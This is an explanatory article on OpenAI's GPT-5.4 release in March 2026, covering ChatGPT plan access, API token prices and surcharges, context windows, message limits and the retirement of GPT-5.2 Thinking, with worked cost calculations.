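# GPT-5.4: who could use it, what it cost, and the retirement of GPT-5.2 Thinking

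## ChatGPT plans, the API and the models before GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 is a large language model, a program trained on text to write, reason and operate other software. OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 5 March 2026. In ChatGPT the model is called GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a more expensive version for the hardest tasks is called GPT-5.4 Pro. On the same day, OpenAI moved the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, to a menu of older models and set a date to remove it. As of December 2026, OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-5.4, and GPT-6.2 Sol is for everyday work, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

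### Two ways to pay

Most people use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, in an app or on the web. They pay a fixed monthly fee, or nothing on the free plan, and get as much use as their plan allows. When they reach a limit, ChatGPT may switch them to a smaller model. From 18 March 2026, for example, it switched paying users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

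Developers who want a model inside their own software use the application programming interface (API). Their program sends text to the model and receives text back. OpenAI charges for each token, a small unit of text, sent or received, so a month without requests costs nothing. A badly written program can run up a large bill by repeatedly sending the same long document.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT credits separate from API credits. In March 2026, for example, it offered verified university students in the United States and Canada $100 in ChatGPT credits for its coding tool, and specified that these were not API credits.

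Codex, the coding tool, is the exception because it can be used through either a ChatGPT plan or the API. It is an agent that reads files, edits them and runs the result, often for a long stretch without help. A programmer can sign in with a ChatGPT account and use the plan's allowance, or connect Codex to the API and pay by the token. In March 2026 every personal ChatGPT plan included some Codex use, even Free and Go, and Plus and Pro subscribers could buy credits when their allowance ran out. On 2 April OpenAI also began offering companies Codex-only seats, which had no fixed fee or rate limits and were billed by token use. The price of using GPT-5.4 in Codex therefore depends on the payment arrangement, and the same job may cost one programmer nothing beyond the subscription and another a metered sum.

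### The plans of March 2026

OpenAI sold ChatGPT to individuals at three prices when GPT-5.4 came out. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), dated 16 January, listed Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200 in the United States. The technology news site VentureBeat gave the same figures for Plus and Pro in its report on the launch.

OpenAI renamed its ChatGPT plan for small companies from Team to Business on 29 August 2025, but still used the name Team in the GPT-5.4 launch post. With annual billing, the plan cost $25 per user per month, the same as when OpenAI introduced it. The best evidence for the monthly billing price near the launch is from Subchoice, a price tracker, which listed $30 per user and a minimum of two users on 1 March 2026. Subchoice is a weaker source than OpenAI's own pages, but its annual billing price matches theirs.

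| Plan | US price per month, March 2026 | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Everyday chat within limits; advertisements for some US users |
| Go | $8 | Ten times the messages, file uploads and images of Free; advertisements for some US users |
| Plus | $20 | Fuller access to reasoning models, a choice of older models, Codex, higher limits than Go |
| Team (Business) | $25 per user on annual billing, $30 on monthly billing | A shared workspace with central billing and administrator controls |
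| Pro | $200 | The Pro models, the most memory and context, early previews of new features |
| Enterprise | No published price | A managed workspace for large organisations |
| Edu | No published price | A managed workspace for universities and schools |

Two of these prices changed within five weeks of the launch. On 2 April OpenAI cut the annual Business rate to $20 per seat, and on 9 April it added a $100 version of the Pro plan, with unlimited access to GPT-5.4 and some access to GPT-5.4 Pro. The $200 version stayed on sale with the highest limits. Accounts of GPT-5.4 from later in the spring may therefore list the Pro plan at $100, half its launch price.

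### Instant, Thinking and Pro models

ChatGPT's main models differ in how long they work before answering. An Instant model replies at once and suits everyday questions. A Thinking model works through the problem first, which may take seconds or minutes. The Pro models take longest. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 Pro, it recommended the model for difficult questions "where a higher-quality answer is worth the wait".

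On 17 March 2026 OpenAI simplified the model picker, the menu for choosing a model, so that paying users saw Instant, Thinking and Pro, depending on their plan. Older models were behind a Configure button, which also led to a setting that let ChatGPT switch from Instant to Thinking automatically. The menu has since changed, and people who select GPT-6 now choose a thinking level of Instant, Medium, High, Extra High or Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

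"Pro" names both a kind of model and a subscription plan. GPT-5.4 Pro is a model. Enterprise customers could use it without buying the Pro plan, and developers with an API account could use it without any subscription.

The API uses different names for the same models. According to OpenAI's training site for customers, GPT-5.4 Thinking is `gpt-5.4`, GPT-5.4 Pro is `gpt-5.4-pro`, and GPT-5.3 Instant is `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. Developers can also request a dated version, `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, which OpenAI keeps fixed so that a program behaves the same over time.

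### Tokens, reasoning and the context window

Suppose a library's website sends readers' questions to GPT-5.4 through the API. When a reader asks, "Can I renew a book that is two days late?", the website's software puts the library's lending rules before the question and sends both to the model. The token counts in this example are invented but realistic.

A **token** is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. The question is about 11 tokens and the rules, a few pages of text, are about 2,000, so the library has sent 2,011 tokens of input.

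Before it answers, the model writes out its reasoning, looking for the rule on late books and checking whether two days falls within a grace period. The tokens in this text are called **reasoning tokens**. OpenAI bills them as output even if the reader never sees them, and output costs more per token than input. If the reasoning takes 300 tokens and the answer takes 40, the library pays for 340 output tokens.

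A model with a higher price per token can therefore cost less per task if it uses fewer reasoning tokens. GPT-5.4 has higher rates than GPT-5.2, and an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that one of three reasons for the increase was more efficient reasoning, which uses fewer reasoning tokens for comparable tasks.

**Reasoning effort** is the setting that controls how much of this working the model does. For GPT-5.4 in the API, it runs from `none` to `xhigh`. At `none` the model would skip the 300 tokens and just answer the library's reader, while at `xhigh` it might use thousands. In OpenAI's test of simulated customer-service tasks for a telephone company, where the model has to use software tools and deal with a simulated customer, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% at `xhigh` and 64.3% at `none`. A benchmark score for GPT-5.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting, and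 nearly all the scores in OpenAI's launch post come from `xhigh`.

ChatGPT had a similar control in early 2026, with settings that included Light, Standard and Extended. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the Light and Standard thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The change also accidentally shortened Extended, and OpenAI did not fix this until 4 February, so subscribers who chose that setting got less reasoning under the same label for 25 days. OpenAI trimmed Standard again on 3 February. Subscribers' impressions of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and of how GPT-5.4 Thinking compares with it, therefore depend partly on when they used GPT-5.2 Thinking.

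When a second library reader asks about reserving a film, the software sends the same 2,000 tokens of rules, followed by the new question. OpenAI's servers can reuse the work they did on the rules, so OpenAI bills that part as **cached input**, which for GPT-5.4 costs a tenth of the normal input rate. The new question is billed at the full rate. For a business that sends the same instructions thousands of times a day, this discount can matter more than the headline rate.

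The **context window** is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle at once. It has to hold the rules, the question, the working and the answer. The first exchange took only 2,351 tokens, but a long conversation can take far more, because ChatGPT has to give the model the earlier messages again each time the user adds one.

On 20 February 2026 OpenAI raised ChatGPT's context window from 196,000 tokens to 256,000 for people who select Thinking manually. Half of that is for input and half for output. GPT-5.4 Thinking kept the same window as GPT-5.2 Thinking. Developers who use GPT-5.4 through the API can use the often-mentioned context of up to a million tokens, but ChatGPT subscribers never had it in ordinary chats.

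### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 belongs to a series that began with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The Apple news site 9to5Mac, looking back on it, describes GPT-5.2 as a "code red" release, OpenAI's response to Google's competing Gemini models. The steps from there were:

- 11 December 2025: GPT-5.2, in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions.
- 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, which combined OpenAI's methods for training Codex models and GPT-5 models.
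- 3 March 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI intended to give more accurate answers with fewer needless caveats.
- 5 March 2026: GPT-5.4, as GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The first and last of these are exactly twelve weeks apart. OpenAI did not release a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so people who used the reasoning model in ChatGPT went directly from 5.2 to 5.4.

OpenAI gave two reasons for numbering the model 5.4. It was the company's first mainline reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI wanted the name "to reflect that jump". OpenAI also wanted to simplify the choice of model in Codex, where programmers had previously chosen between a specialist coding model and a general one. A single model with a higher number than both was clearly the newer choice. The number therefore reflects product naming as much as ability, and the step from 5.2 to 5.4 does not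 measure how much the model improved.

The launch post adds that users could expect Instant and Thinking models "to evolve at different speeds". On 5 March the current versions already differed, with Instant at 5.3 and Thinking at 5.4. The two models had different purposes, so a subscriber who saw both in the menu had no reason to think 5.3 was out of date. On 5 May OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant, so the Instant line never had a 5.4.

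### Retirement, deprecation and shutdown

OpenAI withdraws old models from ChatGPT and from the API separately. **Retirement** means removing a model from ChatGPT. Before a replaced model is retired, paying users can usually still choose it for a limited time; in March 2026 it was under Legacy Models in the model picker. After retirement, users keep their old conversations, but a newer model answers in them. For example, when OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, conversations with GPT-5.1 Thinking continued on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had been released six days earlier.

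**Shutdown** is the removal of a model from the API. From that day, any program that requests the model gets an error until its developer changes the model name in the code. Because this can break a working product, OpenAI announces shutdowns in advance. During the notice period, called **deprecation**, the model still works, but developers need to switch to another one.

A model retired from ChatGPT can remain available through the API. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a popular older model, and several others from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that there were "no API changes at this time", so developers could still use GPT-4o after subscribers lost it. OpenAI uses its terms somewhat loosely. It speaks of "sunsetting" models, and in March 2026 it published a "deprecation notice" for an old research feature of ChatGPT that had nothing to do with the API. The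 launch post is clear that 5 June 2026 is the date GPT-5.2 Thinking will be retired from ChatGPT.

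## Who could use GPT-5.4: OpenAI's announcement and help pages

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.4 Thinking to subscribers on the Plus, Team and Pro plans, where it replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking. Enterprise and Edu customers could get it immediately only if an administrator turned on early access for the whole organisation. GPT-5.4 Pro went to the Pro and Enterprise plans. OpenAI set out these rules in its launch post and did not list Free or Go for either model. Developers could use both models through the API the same day.

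| Plan | GPT-5.4 Thinking from 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March | Added by 9 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | GPT-5.4 mini, through the Thinking option |
| Go | No | No | GPT-5.4 mini, through the Thinking option |
| Plus | Yes | No | GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback at the limit |
| Team (Business) | Yes | No | GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback at the limit |
| Pro | Yes | Yes | The same fallback, and a $100 version of the plan |
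| Enterprise | With early access on, otherwise after about a week | Yes, probably under the same early-access rule | GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback at the limit |
| Edu | With early access on, otherwise after about a week | Not listed | GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback at the limit |

The least certain entry is GPT-5.4 Pro for Edu. OpenAI did not include Edu when it listed the plans that would get the model. But six days later, it told Enterprise and Edu customers that their old GPT-5.1 Pro conversations would continue on GPT-5.4 Pro (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, 2026). The same announcement appears in the notes for ordinary subscribers, so OpenAI may have copied it without checking that it applied to every plan.

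Access through Codex is also unclear. OpenAI's launch post offered GPT-5.4 Pro in ChatGPT and the API, while *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026), an article on OpenAI's training site, adds Codex. OpenAI did not specify at launch which plans would get the ordinary GPT-5.4 in Codex. Even the Free plan included some Codex use that month, so some Free users may have used GPT-5.4 there before they could use any version of it in chat.

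These pages are evidence of what OpenAI promised each plan, but much weaker evidence of when a particular account received it, because the company also wrote that the rollout in ChatGPT and Codex would be gradual. A Plus subscriber who still saw only GPT-5.2 Thinking on the evening of 5 March was not necessarily seeing a fault. Features also arrived unevenly. GPT-5.4 Thinking could outline its plan before a long answer and take new instructions while it worked, but OpenAI first offered this only on the web and in the Android app, with the iPhone app to follow.

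OpenAI rated GPT-5.4's cybersecurity ability as "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and deployed the model with extra monitoring. Its filters could block individual requests from certain customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from retaining their data, even if their plan included GPT-5.4. OpenAI warned that the filters would sometimes block harmless requests.

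### The early-access switch

At a university on the Edu plan, an administrator can turn early access to new models on or off under Permissions + Roles in the settings of the workspace, the ChatGPT environment that staff and students share. If early access is on when OpenAI releases a model, eligible members see the model in their picker as the rollout reaches them. Otherwise, they see no change until the early-access period ends, which OpenAI puts at about seven days after a launch. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would have been around 12 March.

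The switch stays as the administrator leaves it, so a university that turned it on for GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March should have received GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later without changing anything. But OpenAI last edited the article on 29 May and describes the switch as "now" persistent, so it may have worked differently in March.

A second switch controls legacy models and works independently of the early access switch. Suppose the university has early access off and legacy models on. For the first week, its members would keep using GPT-5.2 Thinking as their normal reasoning model. Once GPT-5.4 Thinking arrived, they could still pick GPT-5.2 Thinking from the legacy list. If legacy models were off, they would lose the old model when they gained the new one. An administrator who wanted staff to compare the two models from launch day would need both switches on.

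OpenAI did not give the launch of GPT-5.4 its own entry in the Enterprise and Edu notes, so the evidence for these rules comes mostly from the launch post and the training article. The rules are consistent with how OpenAI handled GPT-5.2, which it brought to Enterprise and Edu through early access in December 2025, and GPT-5.3 Instant, which was off by default for both on 3 March. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI directed administrators to a "Models" section of the settings instead of Permissions + Roles, so anyone following the notes that week may have had to search for the setting.

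Administrators can also grant or withhold a model by role, so two members of one workspace may see different models in their menus. According to a later OpenAI help page about GPT-5.5, if an administrator withdraws a model while someone is using it, the existing chat stops accepting new messages and ChatGPT suggests another model.

### Conflicting press reports about Plus and Free

Two news reports on the launch do not match OpenAI's rules. Engadget implied that Plus subscribers would not get the new model, and VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT could route Free users' questions to GPT-5.4.

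Engadget was wrong about Plus. OpenAI named it first among the plans that would have GPT-5.4 Thinking "starting today". Engadget may have confused the model with GPT-5.4 Pro, which Plus subscribers could not use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking* both list Plus, Team and Pro, but their agreement adds little evidence because the reporters were presumably working from the same announcement.

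VentureBeat's claim is harder to dismiss, because ChatGPT used to work that way. It automatically sent a Free user's question to a Thinking model if it classified the question as needing reasoning. According to its ChatGPT release notes (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI ended this for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025. From then on they got an Instant model by default and had to select Thinking themselves. OpenAI recorded no return to automatic switching for them before GPT-5.4 launched. On 5 March a Free user's ordinary question should therefore have gone to GPT-5.3 Instant, which was still the default according to TechRadar. 9to5Google also concluded that Free users did not seem to be included "for now".

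However, OpenAI's June help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* again describes the default for all logged-in users as a system that switches automatically. OpenAI may have brought the feature back by then, or the page may have kept some old wording. For March, the dated entry from December is better evidence than a help page about a later model.

### GPT-5.4 mini and the $100 Pro plan

Free and Go users got GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, in chat on 18 March. They could use it by opening the + menu and selecting Thinking. Paying users could not select GPT-5.4 mini and got it only as a fallback when they reached their limit. OpenAI announced at the same time that GPT-5 Thinking mini, an older small model, would stop being selectable in 30 days, which would be 17 April.

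Enterprise customers could also make GPT-5.4 mini the default for automatic switching, so that when ChatGPT switched to reasoning for a question, it would use the small model instead of the full one.

After OpenAI simplified the model picker on 17 March and added GPT-5.4 mini a day later, choosing "Thinking" gave Plus subscribers GPT-5.4 Thinking and Free users GPT-5.4 mini. The shared label probably explains why Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), a comparison of plans "as of March 2026", lists one GPT-5.4 Thinking message a day for Free users, when OpenAI's own notes list only the mini for them.

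The new picker also put the thinking-effort setting behind the Configure button. About six weeks later, on 28 April, OpenAI moved the setting into the picker itself for Plus, Pro and Business, and made the same change for Enterprise and Edu on 6 May.

On 9 April, OpenAI added a $100 version of the Pro plan, which halved the price of using GPT-5.4 Pro in ChatGPT for individuals. OpenAI did not specify how much GPT-5.4 Pro use the plan included. It aimed the plan at people who run long Codex sessions, offering five times the Codex use of Plus as standard and up to ten times for a limited period.

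OpenAI also rearranged the Plus allowance on the same day, as a temporary Codex promotion was ending. The new arrangement allowed more sessions spread over the week but left less room for long sessions on a single day. A programmer who worked in one weekend burst could run out sooner than before, although the price stayed at $20.

Neither Plus nor Business got access to GPT-5.4 Pro in April. By June, OpenAI was offering the successor model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to Business and Edu as well as Pro and Enterprise, but still not to Plus.

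### Message limits

The clearest dated figure comes from *OpenAI Tightened ChatGPT Limits* (2026), published on 17 April by the web development company PAS7 Studio. Citing OpenAI's help article on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, it reports that Plus and Business users could send up to 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Once they reached that limit, they could no longer select the model manually.

That is a generous limit for someone typing questions. It allows about 430 messages a day for a week, or roughly one every three and a half minutes around the clock.

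Zenken gives the same 3,000 for Plus but describes Business as "near-unlimited". PAS7 Studio cites a specific OpenAI article, so its figure for Business is probably more reliable. For the faster GPT-5.3 Instant, Zenken lists 10 messages every five hours on Free and 160 every three hours on Plus. OpenAI's June help page lists the same 160 for Plus with GPT-5.5, which makes Zenken's March number more credible.

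The June page also contains two rules that may have applied to GPT-5.4. Go users could send 10 messages every five hours with Thinking turned on. When ChatGPT automatically switched a question from Instant to Thinking, the message did not count toward the limit for manually choosing Thinking. If the second rule was already in force in March, a subscriber could have used GPT-5.4 Thinking somewhat more than 3,000 times in a week.

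An "unlimited" plan still had conditions. By June, OpenAI was telling Pro subscribers that some models had separate allowances and might be unavailable until these reset. It also prohibited automated data extraction, account sharing and resale, and could temporarily restrict accounts it suspected of any of these.

PAS7 Studio attributes the tighter limits partly to a shortage of computing capacity. It cites an engineering post about Codex and the video generator Sora, in which OpenAI wrote that demand had exceeded expectations, so raising everyone's limits no longer worked. The post helps explain the new Codex allowances of April, but it is only indirect evidence about the weekly limit on chat messages.

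### Why the million-token window did not reach ChatGPT

How much of GPT-5.4's advertised million-token window a person could use depended on where they used the model.

| Where | Context window | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 256,000 tokens: 128,000 for input and 128,000 for output | The user has to select Thinking manually |
| Codex | 272,000 tokens as standard, up to 1 million as an experiment | The developer has to change two settings, and requests above 272,000 use up the allowance twice as fast |
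| API | 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 128,000 for output | Input above 272,000 tokens costs more |

The lending rules of the library in the earlier example were about 2,000 tokens long. ChatGPT's input allowance would hold 64 documents of that length. The API would hold about 460, even with the full 128,000 tokens set aside for output.

OpenAI did not say why it left the ChatGPT window unchanged, but cost is a likely reason. The company counts very long requests double in Codex and charges extra for them in the API, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays a fixed fee. Each new message sends the earlier conversation back to the model, so a chat that had grown to 900,000 tokens could be expensive to continue even if the next question were one line long.

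Accuracy may have mattered too. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 could find the right passage among eight similar ones in a long text. The model scored 79.3% on texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, 57.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000, and 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million. Someone who pasted several books into ChatGPT and asked about one detail could easily have got a wrong answer. Both explanations are inferences from OpenAI's figures, and the company has not confirmed either.

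According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking managed its context better than its predecessor, which helped it reason for longer. On 25 March, ChatGPT also began turning pastes of more than 5,000 characters into attachments for Plus, Pro and Business users, partly to stop one large paste from filling the context window.

Pro subscribers may have had a context window larger than 256,000 tokens later in the spring. By June OpenAI listed 400,000 tokens for Thinking on the Pro plan, 272,000 of them for input, and 256,000 on the other paid plans. *ChatGPT Plans*, an online summary of OpenAI's pricing page from when the page listed GPT-5.4, also gives 400,000 for Pro. This is weak evidence that the larger window arrived before GPT-5.5. OpenAI had announced 256,000 in February without separating the plans and reported no change at the launch of GPT-5.4, so the increase probably came after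 5 March.

Subscribers who let ChatGPT choose the model could not count on either figure. In June the context window for Instant was 32,000 tokens on Plus and Business, an eighth of what those subscribers got by choosing Thinking.

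## API prices: the published rates and what a request costs

Developers who use GPT-5.4 through the API can fill its million-token context window, but they pay for every token. When GPT-5.4 launched on 5 March 2026, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-5.2, which remained available, cost $1.75 and $14. The table also includes GPT-5.4 mini, whose first fixed version dates from 17 March, and GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model in the family.

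| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 | No cached rate | $168 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $30 | No cached rate | $180 |

All six models still had these rates in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*, the company's full price list.

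The price of input rose 43% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the price of output rose 7%. The increase therefore matters more for requests with long inputs and short outputs, such as a one-line verdict on a long contract, than for a long program written from a short description. Prices for the Pro models rose by the same percentages. Programmers who moved from GPT-5.3-Codex faced the same increase because it had the same rates as GPT-5.2.

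GPT-5.4 Pro costs 12 times as much as GPT-5.4 for both input and output. In practice the gap is often wider, partly because GPT-5.4 Pro has no discounted rate for cached input. A developer who resends the same instructions pays $30 per million tokens on GPT-5.4 Pro, 120 times the $0.25 cached rate on GPT-5.4.

Reasoning can widen the gap further. GPT-5.4's default reasoning effort in the API is `none`. The lowest setting for GPT-5.4 Pro is `medium`, and some requests take several minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Pro*. A developer who switches from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 Pro by changing only the model's name will therefore start paying for reasoning tokens as well as a higher rate.

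GPT-5.4 mini costs 30% as much as GPT-5.4, and nano about 8%. Both cost much more than the small models of the GPT-5 generation. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 for input and $2 for output, while GPT-5.4 mini costs three times as much for input and more than twice as much for output. Nano's input rate quadrupled, from $0.05 to $0.20. OpenAI was still selling the older small models in September, so developers did not have to pay the higher rates immediately.

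### Discounts and surcharges

The standard rates apply to an ordinary request that OpenAI answers at normal speed. Four adjustments can change them:

| How the developer uses the model | GPT-5.4 input | GPT-5.4 output | GPT-5.4 Pro input | GPT-5.4 Pro output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.50 | $15 | $30 | $180 |
| Batch or Flex | $1.25 | $7.50 | $15 | $90 |
| Priority | $5 | $30 | No rate listed | No rate listed |
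| Regional processing | $2.75 | $16.50 | $33 | $198 |
| Prompt over 272,000 tokens | $5 | $22.50 | $60 | $270 |

With **Batch**, a developer uploads a file of requests and collects the answers later, normally within a day. **Flex** takes requests one at a time but answers more slowly than the standard service, and may reject some when OpenAI's servers are busy. Both cost half the standard rate and suit work that can wait, such as sorting ten years of letters by subject. An application that answers users while they wait at a screen would need the standard service.

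**Priority** costs twice the normal price for faster output. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI advertised up to 1.5 times the normal token speed from the same model. OpenAI replaced Priority with Fast mode on 30 July 2026, and requests with the old label still work, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

**Regional processing** keeps a customer's data within a chosen part of the world, which some companies need for legal reasons. OpenAI charges 10% more for it, but only on models released on or after 5 March 2026, the day GPT-5.4 came out, so GPT-5.2 is exempt. Customers who needed regional processing paid 57% more per input token and 18% more per output token when they moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

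The last row of the table applies to prompts with more than 272,000 input tokens, for which OpenAI doubles the input rate and multiplies the output rate by 1.5 "for the full session". The rule covers Standard, Batch and Flex. The September price list has no Fast mode rate for GPT-5.4 prompts of that length.

Tools cost extra. In September, a web search cost $10 per thousand calls, plus the normal rate for the text it returned. Each search therefore cost one cent, the price of 4,000 tokens of GPT-5.4 input, before the charge for the returned text. If an agent searches twenty times to answer a short question, the search fees can exceed the cost of the answer.

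OpenAI also limits how fast a new customer can spend. Customers on the free API tier cannot use GPT-5.4. Customers on the lowest paid tier can use 500,000 tokens a minute with GPT-5.4 and 30,000 with GPT-5.4 Pro. If all those tokens were uncached input at standard rates, a faulty program could spend at most $1.25 a minute on GPT-5.4 and $0.90 on GPT-5.4 Pro. On the highest tier, those maximums rise to $100 and $900.

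### The bill for an ordinary request

Suppose a developer sends a 10,000-token report with a question about it, and the model produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. On GPT-5.4 the input costs 10,000 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2.5 cents, and the output costs 3 cents.

| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.0020 | $0.0025 | $0.0045 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.0075 | $0.0090 | $0.0165 |
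| GPT-5.2 | $0.0175 | $0.0280 | $0.0455 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.0250 | $0.0300 | $0.0550 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.2100 | $0.3360 | $0.5460 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $0.3000 | $0.3600 | $0.6600 |

GPT-5.4 costs about 21% more than GPT-5.2 for this request. A business that sent 100,000 of them a month would pay $4,550 with GPT-5.2, $5,500 with GPT-5.4 and $66,000 with GPT-5.4 Pro.

These totals assume that every model produces 2,000 output tokens, which is unlikely. If the request cost 4.55 cents on GPT-5.4, as it does on GPT-5.2, 2.05 cents would remain after the input charge. That would cover 1,367 output tokens, about 32% fewer than GPT-5.2 used. OpenAI said GPT-5.4 used "significantly fewer tokens" than GPT-5.2 but gave no general percentage, so its statement doesn't show whether this request would cost more or less on GPT-5.4.

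Caching makes it much easier for GPT-5.4 to match GPT-5.2's cost per request. If 9,000 of the 10,000 input tokens repeat an earlier request, the new request costs 3.13 cents on GPT-5.2 and 3.48 cents on GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 breaks even if it uses about 11% fewer output tokens. GPT-5.4 Pro still costs 66 cents, 19 times as much as GPT-5.4.

### When shorter answers cannot offset the increase

The saving that GPT-5.4 needs depends on how much input a request has for each token of output. Let *I* be the number of input tokens, all uncached and the same for both models. Let *O* be the output tokens that GPT-5.2 uses and *P* the output tokens that GPT-5.4 uses. In millionths of a dollar, the bills are:

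GPT-5.2: 1.75 × *I* + 14 × *O*

GPT-5.4: 2.50 × *I* + 15 × *P*

The two are equal when 15 × *P* = 14 × *O* − 0.75 × *I*. Dividing both sides by 15 × *O*, and writing *r* for the ratio of input to GPT-5.2's output (*I* ÷ *O*), gives:

*P* ÷ *O* = 14/15 − *r*/20

The share of output that GPT-5.4 has to save is one minus this, or 1/15 + *r*/20. The first term, about 6.7%, offsets the higher output rate. The second offsets the higher input rate and adds five percentage points for every unit of *r*.

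| Input tokens per token of GPT-5.2 output | Output saving GPT-5.4 needs to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 (the request above) | 32% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 18.7 | 100% |

When a request has about 18.7 input tokens for each output token from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 could match GPT-5.2's cost only by producing no output. Above that ratio, GPT-5.4 costs more however short its answer is. Summaries of long documents easily exceed this ratio. With 50,000 input tokens and a 1,000-token summary, GPT-5.2 costs $0.1015, while GPT-5.4 costs $0.125 for the input alone.

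The formula also holds between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, because each costs exactly 12 times its ordinary version. It still holds if the developer uses Batch or Flex for both models, since both options halve every rate.

In this calculation, a cached input token counts as a tenth of an uncached one. The library in the earlier example sent 2,011 input tokens and got 340 output tokens. If GPT-5.2 produced those 340 tokens, GPT-5.4 would have to produce 36% fewer to cost the same on the first question of the day. On later questions, when the 2,000 tokens of lending rules are cached, it would have to produce only about 10% fewer.

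The assumption that both models receive the same input suits a single question better than an agent job. An agent's earlier output becomes part of its later input, so a model that reaches the result in fewer steps also processes less input. GPT-5.4 can also reduce input by looking up the descriptions of software tools only when it needs them, which cut total tokens by 47% in an OpenAI test with many tools. The ratio of 18.7 is therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5.4 will cost more for long agent jobs.

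### The jump at 272,000 tokens

The surcharge for long prompts applies to the whole prompt, including the first 272,000 tokens. On GPT-5.4, a request with 272,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs about $0.76, with $0.68 for the input and $0.075 for the output. With another 1,000 input tokens, perhaps two pages of text, the input costs $1.365 and the same output costs $0.1125, for a total of about $1.48.

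Those two pages add 72 cents to the bill, compared with a quarter of a cent at the standard rate. On GPT-5.4 Pro, they raise the bill from $9.06 to $17.73.

A developer close to the limit can save money by trimming the prompt or splitting it. Two requests with 136,500 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens each would cost about $0.76 in total, half the price of sending everything in one request. Splitting the prompt only works if the task does not require comparing material from the two halves.

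Caching reduces the price jump but does not remove it. If all but 3,000 of the input tokens came from the cache, the bill would still rise from about 15 cents to 26 cents. A long-running agent can cross the threshold without anyone intending it, because its conversation grows with each step. OpenAI's model page does not define "session", so it is unclear whether a later, shorter request in the same conversation would return to the standard rate.

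OpenAI has not explained why it chose 272,000, but that is what remains of a 400,000-token window after setting aside 128,000 tokens for output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page lists a 400,000-token window for that model, with no surcharge. The higher rates probably begin where a prompt becomes too long for the older, smaller window. The September price list has no long-prompt rate for GPT-5.2 or any other model older than GPT-5.4.

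At these rates, the most expensive single request to GPT-5.4 would use 922,000 uncached input tokens and 128,000 output tokens. It would cost $7.49, or $89.88 on GPT-5.4 Pro, before any regional or tool charges.

### GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's price series

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI raised the price of its main model for the second time in three months, and a much larger increase followed seven weeks later. The table uses standard rates for prompts below the long-context limit. The last column shows the cost for the same 10,000-token report and 2,000-token response.

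| Date | Model | Input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | $0.0325 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | $1.25 | $10 | $0.0325 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $0.0455 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $0.0550 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $0.1100 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.1100 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $0.0550 |
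| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.0220 |
| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, reduced | $2 | $12 | $0.0440 |
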